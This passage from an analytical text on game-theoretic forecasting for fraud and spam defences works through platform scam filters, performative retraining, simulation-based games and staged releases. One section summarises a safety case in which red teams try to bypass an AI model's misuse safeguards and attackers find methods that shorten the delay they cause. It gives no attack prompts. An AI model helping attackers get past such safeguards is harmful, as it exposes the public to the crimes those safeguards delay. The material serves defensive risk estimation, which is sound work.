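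| Agents that learn or converse | A simulator and a way to train or instruct the agents | Heavy computing, and behaviour that is hard to check | The agents may exploit flaws in the simulator or behave unlike people |

### Working backwards

If each actor has only a few options, the analyst can solve the game backwards from the last move, as with the spam table. Suppose the provider, a spammer, a typical user and a competitor have three options each. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible outcomes, and each needs a payoff for all four actors, which makes 324 figures. A spreadsheet can handle that, but with ten options each the analyst would need 40,000 figures. If only the direction of a competitor's reaction matters, the analyst can often work it out from far fewer figures using monotone comparative statics.

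A small error in a payoff can reverse the result, as in the forecasts for a single attacker. The order of moves is also partly a guess, because companies and criminals don't take turns.

### Why several followers make the problem hard

A provider facing a single spammer only needs to predict the spammer's best response to each filter it might choose. If users and a competitor also react, and all three respond to one another, the provider needs to find a Nash equilibrium among them for each filter, and there may be more than one. For instance, the two airlines in the previous section could end up both screening luggage or both not screening. A third company whose profit depended on them would have two forecasts for the same decision and couldn't tell from the payoffs alone which to believe.

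A slight change to the filter can also move the followers from one equilibrium to another, so the provider's payoff may change abruptly. Methods that improve a filter through small adjustments then stop working. Checking every case takes too long if there are many followers, since even 20 competitors with two options each have more than a million combinations of choices. Tong and colleagues avoided these problems by giving all their companies the same data and simplifying their costs.

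*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) combines competing banks, money launderers and a regulator in one model. The banks jointly train a system to detect laundering, the regulator freezes suspicious transfers, and the launderers see which transfers were frozen and then plan the next ones. Each bank has a reason to understate the risks it finds, because all the banks benefit from better detection but each pays its own compliance costs.

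Ni and colleagues prove some results under simplifying assumptions and illustrate them with a simulation of 1.4 million transactions, which they say doesn't establish the theory. Banks that shared nothing reached 54% of the best achievable welfare, and compulsory sharing raised this only to 56%. Rewarding banks for reports that later proved accurate raised it to 87%. In theory, sharing without such rewards can do worse than no sharing when competition is intense, though it didn't here.

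### Retraining until the filter settles

A provider that retrains its filter every month can wait for people to react, train on the new data and repeat, so it doesn't have to predict their reactions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this process converges. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

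Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people have reacted to that model. Retraining replaces θ with

the θ′ that has the lowest average loss on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as an equilibrium, because the decision-maker has no incentive to choose another model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always reaches a single stable model if

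ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how strongly people react. If the parameters change by some distance, the data shift by at most ε times that distance. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum, and γ is its least curvature. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, five rounds reduce the distance to at most about 3% of what it was.

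Suppose that each month the provider gives all sign-ups from one network the same risk score, equal to the percentage of the network's sign-ups that were spam the month before. A higher score drives spammers away, so the percentage of spam that month is 60 − ε × score. With squared errors, γ and β are equal, and the scores should settle if ε is below 1. If ε is 0.5 and the first score is 0, the next scores are 60, 30, 45 and 37.5, and they approach 40. If ε is 1, the scores alternate between 60 and 0 forever.

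A sudden reaction causes the same trouble. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The true value is then 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0, and every prediction is as wrong as possible. A constant prediction of 0.5 would have a quarter of the squared error, but retraining never reaches it. In the account filter, the reaction is similarly sudden if all spammers earn $2.50 per account, because they all stop at a threshold of 0.7. If their incomes differ, as in the draws over attacker types, they leave more gradually and retraining is more likely to settle.

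Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that kept retraining its credit-scoring model. They used data on 18,357 people and let simulated applicants alter three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and failed to settle when they were easy to change. However, the condition is stricter than necessary. When the lender adjusted its model in small steps instead of fully retraining it, the process also settled for small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the condition for that method.

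A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but it may still be a poor choice, because another model might produce data that are easier to handle. Perdomo and colleagues show that the model with the lowest loss after everyone has reacted is the Stackelberg solution. In the earlier sales-text example, this solution was a weight of 2, but a provider at the stable weight of 4 had no reason to change it. If people react only weakly, the stable model is close to the Stackelberg solution.

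The guarantee may not apply to many modern filters, because the loss of a neural network generally isn't bowl-shaped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any of the three conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can settle without a bowl-shaped loss, but it makes different assumptions about how the data react. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier proofs assume that small changes in a model cause only small changes in the data.

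In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, a given model must also produce the same data whenever a company releases it. A competitor's new filter or a newly invented attack breaks this assumption. Each round takes place in the live system, so mistakes affect real customers while the filter adjusts.

### Estimating the game by simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis instead uses a simulator to test the reactions. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes the five-step process.

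1. Build a simulator of the market, with its random events.
2. List a few strategies for each actor, such as "attack the company where past attacks worked best".
3. Simulate each combination of strategies many times and average every actor's payoff.
4. Find the Nash equilibria of the resulting payoff table.
5. Search for new strategies that would beat those equilibria, add them and repeat.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with three bidders in a series of auctions. Each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what an item is worth to them. The researchers simulated every distinct combination 10,000 times. If all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. If one of them switches to 50%, that bidder earns only 44.2. All three bidding 30% is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

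Ordinary agent-based simulation uses fixed rules for how people behave, so the analyst can get almost any result by changing them. Wellman and colleagues see searching for equilibria as a way to narrow the results, because it rules out behaviour that an actor would have a reason to abandon.

The number of simulation runs needed rises quickly with the number of actors and strategies. The three bidders were interchangeable, so they had only ten distinct combinations of strategies, but simulating these still took 100,000 runs. A single run of one supply-chain game took seven hours of processor time, so 100,000 runs would have taken one processor 80 years. In that game, the researchers cut the number of runs needed by up to half by correcting for lucky and unlucky levels of demand.

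With too few runs, the table can contain equilibria that don't exist in the true game. Wellman and colleagues tested 100 random auction games and found many false equilibria with 100 runs per combination. These steadily disappeared as they increased the number of runs to 1,000. But if every payoff in the table is within $1 of its true value, nobody playing an equilibrium of the estimated game can gain more than $2 by switching to another strategy on the list.

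A missing strategy can do more damage, and adding strategies can at first make the forecast worse. In a small two-player game in the survey, the players have four strategies. When the analyst knows only the first, a player can gain 3 by switching from the predicted equilibrium to the fourth. Adding the second strategy raises this gain to 4, and adding the third raises it to 5. The gain falls to zero only when the analyst adds the fourth.

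In *Fraud Risk Mitigation in Real-Time Payments*, Mayo, Grabill and Wellman apply the method to a problem close to the e-mail provider's. They simulate four banks, 200 customers and a fraudster who impersonates customers. Each bank chooses the largest payment it will send instantly and how much to spend on detecting fraud in instant payments, for a total of 24 strategies. The fraudster has 12 strategies, including attacking the bank with the highest limit or the one where he has succeeded most often. If the banks are interchangeable, there are 210,600 distinct combinations of strategies.

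Mayo and colleagues found equilibria for nine versions of the game. As banks became liable for more of the fraud, they continued to offer instant payments but more often combined limits with a high level of detection. The fraudster then began to attempt ordinary payments as well, and tended to choose banks where he had succeeded before. The banks' choices hurt the fraudster and had little effect on customers. But customers in this game follow fixed rules and choose a bank before play begins, so a bank can't use the result to estimate how many would leave after a wrongful block.

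Any actor whose behaviour the simulator fixes in advance creates the same problem. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. It assumes that every bank adopts the new policy and that receiving banks don't change how they block suspicious money in response, so it can't predict whether fraudsters would move to a bank that hadn't adopted the policy. The simulated accounts that receive stolen money are also much easier to tell apart from honest ones than real accounts are, so *PixSim* leaves detecting such accounts out of its scope. A filter tested on the simulated accounts would appear far more accurate than it would be on real ones.

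### Agents that learn or converse

An analyst can have a program discover strategies instead of listing them by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and repeats those that earn the most reward. Policy-space response oracles, a method researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses reinforcement learning for the fifth step above. It trains a new strategy against a mixture of the opponents' existing strategies, adds it to the table and repeats the process.

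The mixture affects what the program learns. If it trains only against the latest opponent, it may forget how to beat earlier ones. Training against all earlier strategies equally is essentially fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player responds to how often the others have used each strategy. Wellman and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which mixture works best for a given game.

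Learning agents can also settle on false beliefs about their opponents. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, simulate an attacker and a defender who each start with several possible models of the network and the opponent, all of which may be wrong. They prove that each side's beliefs approach whichever of its models fits best, and that both sides can then keep acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. Their real-life example is the 2017 NotPetya attack, which security researchers first took for ransomware. Many organisations therefore responded as they would to a demand for money, although the malware's designers meant it to destroy data.

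To make their simulation realistic, Hammar and colleagues measured attacks on a working replica of a company network with 64 virtual servers. In tests on the replica, their defence outperformed the intrusion detection system Snort in several respects, including the share of attacks blocked. But their game is zero-sum and has no competitors, so it can't predict displacement.

Language models can simulate actors whose options are hard to list, such as a scammer who can write anything. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, argues that language-model agents could replace the perfectly rational players of classical game theory. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a scammer talking to someone who may be a real victim or an AI agent posing as one. The scammer keeps revising his estimate of which one he is talking to. Testing people more carefully helps him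 avoid the agents but takes more time.

A language model may also pick up clues that no real person would have. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests AI banking assistants on 107 simulated frauds with attackers who adapt, replaced account labels such as "victim" and "mule" with neutral names because the labels could have given away the answer. An agent playing a criminal may refuse to commit fraud, or behave as criminals do in its training data. Agreement among a hundred copies of one model is weak evidence, since they may all make the same mistake.

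### Two platforms and their scammers

The next example has few enough options to solve by working backwards. All its figures are invented.

Scammers make 200,000 attempts a year on two payment platforms, A and B, half of them on each. A successful scam earns the attacker $60 and costs the platform $100, and every attempt costs the attacker $8. Both platforms have a filter that stops 70% of attempts. A is considering a stricter one that stops 90%. Attackers can adapt to it for an extra $1 per attempt, which reduces the share it stops to 80%.

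Platform A has 600,000 users and platform B has 400,000. The stricter filter wrongly blocks 2% of users instead of 0.5%. Thirty percent of blocked users leave the market altogether, and each was worth $200 a year.

The attackers' profit per attempt depends on the filter they face.

| Filter | Success rate | Average income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 30% | $18 | $8 | $10 |
| Stricter, before attackers adapt | 10% | $6 | $8 | −$2 |
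| Stricter, after they adapt | 20% | $12 | $9 | $3 |

**Nobody reacts.** A's annual losses to scams fall from $3.0 million (100,000 × 30% × $100) to $1.0 million (100,000 × 10% × $100), a gain of $2.0 million a year. A test on last year's attempts would predict this gain.

**Users leave.** The filter wrongly blocks another 1.5% of A's users, or 9,000 people. Of these, 2,700 leave, which costs A $540,000 a year and reduces its gain to $1.46 million.

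**Attackers move to B** because an attempt on A now earns at most $3, compared with $10 on B. A no longer has scam losses and gains $3.0 million − $0.54 million = $2.46 million. B now faces all 200,000 attempts, and its losses double to $6.0 million.

**B matches.** Once B has the stricter filter too, both platforms are equally profitable to attack. If the attackers again divide evenly between them and use their adapted method, A loses 100,000 × 20% × $100 = $2.0 million to scams. Compared with the start, A gains $3.0 million − $2.0 million − $0.54 million = $0.46 million.

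| Stage | A's scam losses | Loss from departing users | A's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present filters | $3.0m | – | – |
| Nobody reacts | $1.0m | $0 | $2.0m |
| Users leave | $1.0m | $0.54m | $1.46m |
| Attackers move to B | $0 | $0.54m | $2.46m |
| B matches | $2.0m | $0.54m | $0.46m |

B does want to match. The stricter filter costs it 400,000 × 1.5% × 30% × $200 = $0.36 million in lost users, and its scam losses fall to $2.0 million. Its total loss is $2.36 million instead of $6.0 million, so matching saves it $3.64 million. It is also $0.64 million better off than before A acted.

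Before B matched the change, A's own records would contain no scams and 12,000 wrongly blocked users, so the stricter filter would look useless. If A looked only at those records, it might undo the change. A filter retrained on them would probably be more lenient, which would give the attackers a reason to return.

### What A should compare its gain with

The table below shows each platform's yearly loss from scams and additional departures, in millions of dollars, with A's loss first.

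| | B keeps its filter | B tightens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its filter** | 3.00, 3.00 | 6.00, 0.36 |
| **A tightens** | 0.54, 6.00 | 2.54, 2.36 |

Each platform loses less by tightening, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to tighten. If A keeps its filter, it can't count on losing only $3.0 million a year, because B has the same reason to tighten. Whoever moves first, A ends up losing $2.54 million a year. Going first helps A only until B responds. If A tightens and B takes three months to match, A gains 0.25 × $2.46 million + 0.75 × $0.46 million = $0.96 million in the first year, compared with neither tightening. If B goes first and A takes three months to match, A is about $0.41 million worse off on the same comparison.

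A's final result also depends on how attackers split their attempts between the two platforms. They earn $3 per attempt on either one, so they gain nothing by splitting evenly, and the even split is an assumption based on what they did before. If more than 61.5% of attempts are on A, A does worse than it did at the start. B has a reason to keep the stricter filter as long as it receives at least 18% of attempts. With A committed to the stricter filter, every split that meets this condition is an equilibrium among the followers, and A's result ranges from a gain of $2.46 million to a loss of $0.82 million.

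The calculation also assumes that the filter wrongly blocks the same 9,000 people every year, so the 2,700 departures happen only once and cost A $540,000 a year. If the filter instead wrongly blocked a different 9,000 people each year, and those who left never returned, departures would cost A about $1.08 million in the second year. That is more than the $1.0 million that A saves on scams once B has matched.

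### How well the filter has to work

The least certain figure is probably the share of attempts that the filter will stop after attackers have adapted. Call it s. If both platforms tighten and the attackers stay, A's yearly gain is

100,000 × $100 × (s − 0.7) − $540,000.

A breaks even when s − 0.7 = 0.054, so the filter has to stop at least 75.4% of attempts in the long run. B has fewer users to lose and breaks even at 73.6%. Between these two rates, B would be better off than at the start and A worse off.

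Attackers quit when an attempt earns less than it costs:

$60 × (1 − s) < $9, so s > 85%.

| Long-run stopping rate | Attackers' profit per attempt | A's yearly gain after B matches |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $9.00 | −$0.54m |
| 75.4% | $5.76 | $0 |
| 80% | $3.00 | $0.46m |
| 84% | $0.60 | $0.86m |
| 86% | Negative, so they quit | $2.46m |

An improvement from 80% to 84% is worth $0.4 million a year to A, and another two percentage points are worth $1.6 million because they drive the attackers out of the market. The jump is this sharp only because every attacker earns $60 from a successful scam. If attackers' earnings varied, some would quit before the rate reached 80%, so the example probably understates A's gain at that rate.

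### When both platforms end up worse off

Even if the attackers adapt so well that the stricter filter eventually stops only 70% of attempts, no more than the present one, each platform still gains by tightening first. If A tightens first, an attempt on A earns the attacker $9, compared with $10 on B, so the attackers move to B. A gains $2.46 million a year, the same as before. If B tightens first, it gains $2.64 million.

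If A has tightened its filter, B loses $6.0 million a year with its old filter and $3.36 million with the stricter one, so B tightens its filter too. The attackers divide between the platforms again, and as many scams succeed as at the start. The platforms are now in a prisoner's dilemma. A is $0.54 million a year worse off than at the start and B is $0.36 million worse off, but neither will relax its filter alone, because all the attackers would move to it and its losses would rise to $6.0 million.

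If B takes more than about 66 days to match A, A still makes a profit in the first year and starts losing money in the second. A platform that looked only at its first-year results might not notice this.

This outcome depends on attackers moving for an extra $1 per attempt. If moving costs them more than that, they stay, and A loses $0.54 million a year from the start, so it has no reason to tighten. A gains as long as at least 18% of its attackers move, but attackers may be slow to notice a $1 difference. An attacker who judges the platforms only by his own results would need about 6,000 attempts on each before a $1 difference in profit was twice its standard error. When the stricter filter stops 80% of attempts, the difference is $7, and about 110 attempts on each platform are enough.

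## Testing the prediction before and after release

Platform A's decision depended mainly on the share of scam attempts the stricter filter would stop once attackers had adapted. The platform needed that share to be at least 75.4%, and the example assumed 80%. Running the filter on last year's attempts would give 90%, the share it stops before anyone adapts. To estimate the long-run share before release, the platform needs testers who know about the filter and keep trying to get past it.

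### Attackers who learn during the test

Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, trained attacks and defences against each other. Their main test used a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attacker sees only the class it returns. He starts with a picture already in the class he wants, then alters it step by step until it closely resembles a picture from another class, checking each time that the classifier's answer hasn't changed. This takes many queries, so the defence looks for queries that resemble earlier suspicious ones. It answers any it finds with the second most likely class, which misleads the attacker without warning him.

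Both sides could improve through reinforcement learning. The attack learned settings such as its step size and, in later rounds, how to disguise its queries. The defence learned how similar a query had to be to count as suspicious. The table gives the share of 100 test attacks that succeeded within 5,000 queries, for each of two published attack methods.

| Defence | Attack | Random search | Boundary estimation |
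|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 5% | 100% |
| None | Trained | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed | Standard | 0% | 7% |
| Fixed | Trained against this defence | 93% | 85% |
| Trained | Standard | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, then frozen | Trained against this defence | 30% | 2% |
| Retrained against that attack | Frozen | 0% | 0% |
| Both train at once (best case for the attack) | | 5% | 23% |

The fixed defence looks excellent against standard attacks but nearly useless against attacks trained against it. Blacklight, a defence that other researchers published in 2022, had the same weakness. Standard attacks succeeded against it 0% and 15% of the time, while trained ones succeeded 98% and 78% of the time. With its standard settings, the random search succeeded only 5% of the time even when there was no defence, which shows that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

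Whichever side trained last usually had the advantage. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that the attack's success rate eventually levels off, so a company should keep training the attack and the defence in turn until it does, rather than stop after a round that the defence wins. Even if none of 100 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which would mean about 3,000 successful scams a year on a platform that faces 100,000 attempts.

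The attacker in these experiments can't give up or choose another target, so the experiments can estimate the share of attempts a filter will stop, but not how many attempts there will be. In the platform example, A would still have to compare that share with the 85% at which attackers quit.

### From testers' effort to expected misuse

AI assistants need adaptive tests too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) cites 2024 tests in which the American and British AI safety institutes found existing models' safeguards highly vulnerable to being bypassed. Those results may not describe current models, but they are a good reason to test new safeguards against people determined to get past them.

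A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues write one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help people with little expertise and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The company estimates the risk in five steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered.
2. Testers, known as a red team, try to get useful answers. The company pays them for succeeding and records how long they take.
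3. Whenever the company would have banned a tester's account, it adds the time needed to open a new one. A separate team measures that time.
4. The company combines these records into E(r), the extra time that an attacker needs to get r requests answered.
5. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how their chance of success grows with time.

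If an attacker can use the answers to Q requests a day, the model adjusts his chance of success, p, as follows:

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days.

Safeguards therefore delay his progress without changing what he can eventually achieve. The expected yearly harm is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success over the different lengths of time that people are willing to spend. The company then subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant didn't exist. (The printed formula for that baseline uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because any safeguard that caused a delay would then give a negative result.)

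Suppose 100 people a year attempt some crime. Each needs answers to 100 requests and can use five answers a day. Safeguards add 60 days to this work, which would take 100 days without an assistant. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success.

| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Protected assistant | 80 | 5 | 0.5 |
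| No assistant | 100 | 3 | 0.3 |

The unprotected assistant adds 3.7 successful crimes a year and the protected one adds 0.2. If each crime does $1 million of damage, the protected assistant adds $200,000 of expected harm a year.

Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share them. The red team searches the internet and black markets for new methods. Suppose it finds one that cuts the delay from 60 days to 5. The crime would then take 25 days, and if 35 people persist that long, the forecast rises from 0.5 successes to 3.5. The company promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing that the risk will exceed its limit. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed completely, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so a month was fast enough, but it would be too slow for a crime that takes only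 a few days.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a company can choose cautious versions of them all. The least realistic assumption is probably that the number of attempts stays the same however easy the crime becomes. In the example, 100 people try whether the crime takes 20 days or 80. An attacker who weighs effort against gain would be more likely to try when it takes 20. The simulation similarly assumes that news of a failed safeguard attracts nobody new.

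The model also treats attempts as independent, although one person can publish a method that saves everybody else weeks. Watching black markets helps, but the red team won't find a method that a criminal group keeps to itself. Requiring testers to be more skilled than attackers on average doesn't solve this either, because a single exceptional attacker may find the method that everyone else uses.

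Finally, the model assumes that people keep sending the same requests however long the safeguards delay them. If the delay were 100 days, the crime would take 120 days with the protected assistant and 100 without it. The model would then predict that the assistant prevents crime, when people would actually stop using it or switch to another AI model. A cautious company would count the assistant's effect as zero in that case.

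### Releasing the change in stages

The safety case doesn't measure how much safeguards harm honest users. To measure this, a company can release the change to a small random group, compare that group with everyone else, and then gradually extend the release. If wrongly blocking one customer has little effect on the others, the difference between the groups in appeals and closed accounts is a fair estimate of the effect on users.

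The same comparison can fail for attackers, because they can move from protected customers to unprotected ones. Suppose a platform has 100,000 customers and faces 1,000 scam attempts a day, of which 30% succeed. It gives a new filter to a random share of customers. Attackers soon discover which customers have the filter and target only the others. Once every customer has the filter, the attackers adapt and succeed 20% of the time.

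| Customers with the new filter | Daily scams per 1,000 protected customers | Daily scams per 1,000 unprotected customers | Total daily scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 3 | 300 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.3 | 300 |
| 50% | 0 | 6 | 300 |
| 90% | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 100% | 2 | – | 200 |

The filter prevents no scams until the platform gives it to everyone, and then it prevents only a third. Yet at every stage of the test, it appears to eliminate scams. The comparison can also miss a real benefit if attackers can't tell who has the filter and all give up, because scams then fall to zero in both groups.

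Statisticians call this problem interference, because one person's result depends on whether other people got the change. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how to detect it in a staged release. In an example from LinkedIn, the measured benefit of a change shrank as more participants in a competitive market received it. A feature that helps one seller outperform others is worth less once the others have it too. In the scam example, the gap between the groups grows instead.

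Their general test uses people whose treatment stayed the same from one stage to the next. It checks whether changes in these people's results are related to the treatment of others who might affect them, such as friends or competitors. The researchers then shuffle the others' treatments many times and count how often a relationship at least as strong appears by chance. The test remains valid if they guess wrongly about who affects whom, but it is less likely to detect interference.

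Han and colleagues designed the test for markets and social networks, not for attackers. A platform could adapt it by checking whether scams rise most among unprotected customers whose neighbours got the filter. If attackers spread evenly across all unprotected customers, this pattern would not appear. The platform could then use a simpler check from the same paper, which looks for changes in the gap between the groups from stage to stage. This check assumes that other changes over time affect everyone equally.

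A platform should also compare the number of scams against unprotected customers with the number those same customers faced before the release. At the 10% stage, this number rises by only a ninth, which ordinary fluctuations could hide, but at the 50% stage it doubles. If attackers find it hard to move between countries or banks, the platform could randomise whole countries or banks instead of individual customers. It would then have fewer groups to compare, so its estimate would be less precise.

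### Why did the number of caught attacks fall?

After full release, a company will probably look first at how many attacks its filter catches. Suppose platform A caught 70,000 of 100,000 attempts a year before the change and catches 45,000 afterwards. Some attackers may have quit, moved to platform B or learned to get past the filter unnoticed. Any of these could produce the same drop, so the company can't tell from the count alone which happened.

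| | Attempts on A | Caught by A | Successful on A | Attempts on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| **Deterrence:** half quit | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| **Displacement:** half move to B | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 150,000 |
| **Undetected evasion:** all stay and adapt | 100,000 | 45,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |

A can distinguish evasion from the other two explanations by counting successful attacks, but it learns about many of them late. The fraud-detection company Sift reports that chargebacks, payments that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them, can take up to 90 days to arrive. A can get an earlier answer by having staff investigate a random sample of the payments it let through. At 10 million payments a year, a sample of 10,000 should contain about 55 scams if attackers have adapted and about 5 if they have quit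 or moved. This works only if the staff can recognise scams that the filter missed.

To tell deterrence from displacement, A needs to know what is happening at B. The two platforms could share their monthly counts of attempted and successful scams. If B refuses, A can look for industry fraud surveys or for criminals advertising tools that work on B. A should also check the other routes into its own system. Facebook's engineers observed in 2011 that spam generally moved to whichever channel combined the least protection with the widest reach.

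All three explanations may be partly true. In that case, A can use the sample to estimate how many attacks succeed, add the number it catches to get total attempts, and compare any fall in attempts with the rise at B. If the fall is larger than the rise, the difference may be due to deterrence or to attackers moving to a target that nobody is counting.

### How quickly attackers and defenders respond

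The forecast should include dates as well as totals. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes an early large-scale defence that ran 25 billion automated checks a day. The paper divides the contest with attackers into four phases.

1. **Attack:** the attack spreads before the company detects it.
2. **Detect:** the company has detected the attack and is preparing a response.
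3. **Defence:** the response works, and the attackers haven't yet noticed.
4. **Mutate:** the attackers change their method.

Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. In one phishing attack, criminals used a few stolen accounts to send messages that tricked other people into revealing their passwords, then used those people's accounts as well. Facebook detected the attack in its eighth hour, and the number of messages fell as the company returned the accounts to their owners.

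Stein and colleagues often preferred a quick response to a more accurate one. They would rather have a false-positive rate of 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. To prolong the Defence phase, Facebook hid a suspected phishing account's messages from everyone except the sender. To prolong the Mutate phase, it relied on features that were hard for attackers to change, such as the network address a message came from rather than its wording. Some attackers responded by sending messages through networks of hijacked computers.

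Facebook also kept small hold-out groups in which its classifiers made decisions but Facebook did not act on them. If a classifier labelled a friend request as unwanted, for instance, engineers could see whether the recipient rejected it. Attackers who can identify a hold-out group may concentrate on it, so picking individual messages at random is safer than exempting whole accounts.

An analyst can use the four phases to test a forecast. Suppose platform A expected attackers to take three months to adapt, but successful scams start rising after a week. A probably overestimated how hard it is for them to adapt, and should recalculate the long-run result without waiting for the end of the year.

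*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Besides blocking or allowing an action, the system can ask the user for a code sent by text message or set a puzzle that is hard for bots. It predicts how each response would affect abuse and honest users, and keeps experimenting so that its data stay current.

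Meta tested the system for two weeks each on Instagram and Facebook against automated activity, such as bots that copy users' data. Compared with hand-written rules, it reduced abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measured harm to honest use. The researchers attribute the difference to how mature the compared systems were on each platform. When attackers learned to evade one response, the system automatically used it less. When staff saw signs that the system was too strict on the mobile website, they added a measure of user experience, and 68% fewer users left.

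The 59% and 4.5% are differences between test groups, so they could overstate the benefit if bots moved from one group to the other.

### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

A company that learns from attackers' behaviour gives them a reason to mislead it. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* with an example of one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. The attacker gains nothing by attacking the guarded target.

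If the defender knows these payoffs, it should guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects to gain 0.75 at either target. If he attacks A, as he does in this model when he is indifferent, the defender loses 0.25 on average.

Now suppose the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs and tries to learn them by varying the guard's schedule and watching where he attacks. The attacker consistently behaves as if A were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that the attacker values both targets equally, and so guards each half the time. The attacker then attacks A and gains 1.5 on average, twice as much as before, and the defender's loss also doubles, to 0.5.

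Gan and colleagues prove that in this family of games, an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to its maximin strategy. A defender would choose this strategy if it knew nothing about the attacker and prepared for the worst, so the defender gains nothing by learning from the attacker's behaviour.

The defender can respond by deliberately departing from the schedule that looks best. Suppose it guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%. Someone who really valued both targets equally would now attack B. To keep up the pretence, the attacker must also attack B, which gains him only about 0.5, compared with the 0.75 he would have gained by behaving honestly from the start. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best such policy when the list of possible attacker types is finite.

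In the randomly generated games, the defender usually lost very little by ignoring deception. The loss was much larger when the possible types included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because other types could then imitate him. The model assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely, and it leaves out what he gives up while the defender is learning. A small spammer is unlikely to pass up profitable attacks when most of the benefit would go to other spammers, but a large criminal group that expects to attack the same company for years has more reason to do so.

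Attackers can also mislead a company more directly. Attackers on Facebook tried to manipulate users' spam reports, so the company considered each reporter's reputation and limited how many reports counted.

### Signs that the forecast is wrong

The signs in this table can have other causes, so an analyst should treat each one as a reason to investigate.

| What the model got wrong | How it shows |
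|---|---|
| Testers were weaker than real attackers | Real attackers get past the defence in less time than the testers did |
| Attackers adapt faster than expected | Caught attacks fall while scams in the random sample rise |
| The model left out a route into the system | Losses continue although the filter stops nearly every attempt it checks |
| The model left out another target | Attempts fall here and rise by a similar number elsewhere |
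| One average attacker stood for many different ones | Some attackers leave at each step, where the model predicted that all would stay or all would go |
| The model underestimated attackers' income or overestimated their costs | Attackers continue for months at what should be a loss |
| Attackers moved between test groups | The measured benefit changes as the release expands, and abuse rises in the unprotected group |
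| Honest users are less patient than expected | Applications fall, even if complaints don't rise |
| A competitor reacted | Attacks return soon after the competitor changes its own defence |
| Attackers misled the company about their aims | They switch targets as soon as the company acts on what it has learned |

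## Choosing a defence in view of the reactions

If tests suggest that a stricter filter would mainly move attackers elsewhere or drive honest users away, a company can consider other changes, each of which gives people different reasons to react.

| Change | Likely reaction of attackers | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Block more | Adapt, move or quit, depending on their profits | More wrongful refusals |
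| Raise the cost of an attack | Those who earn least leave first | They pay too, unless they get the money back |
| Check only suspicious cases | Try to look less suspicious | A few people bear the whole burden |
| Randomise | Retry, or look for an attack that works every time | Similar people get different decisions |
| Mislead attackers | Waste effort until they recognise the false successes | Some get a false answer instead of a refusal |
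| Withhold information | Spend more on testing the defence | They can't correct mistakes |
| Share attack data | Write a separate attack for each company | One company's mistake can follow them to others |
| Make no change | Carry on, perhaps joined by attackers a competitor has driven away | No new refusals, but fraud may grow |

### Costs, checks and shared data

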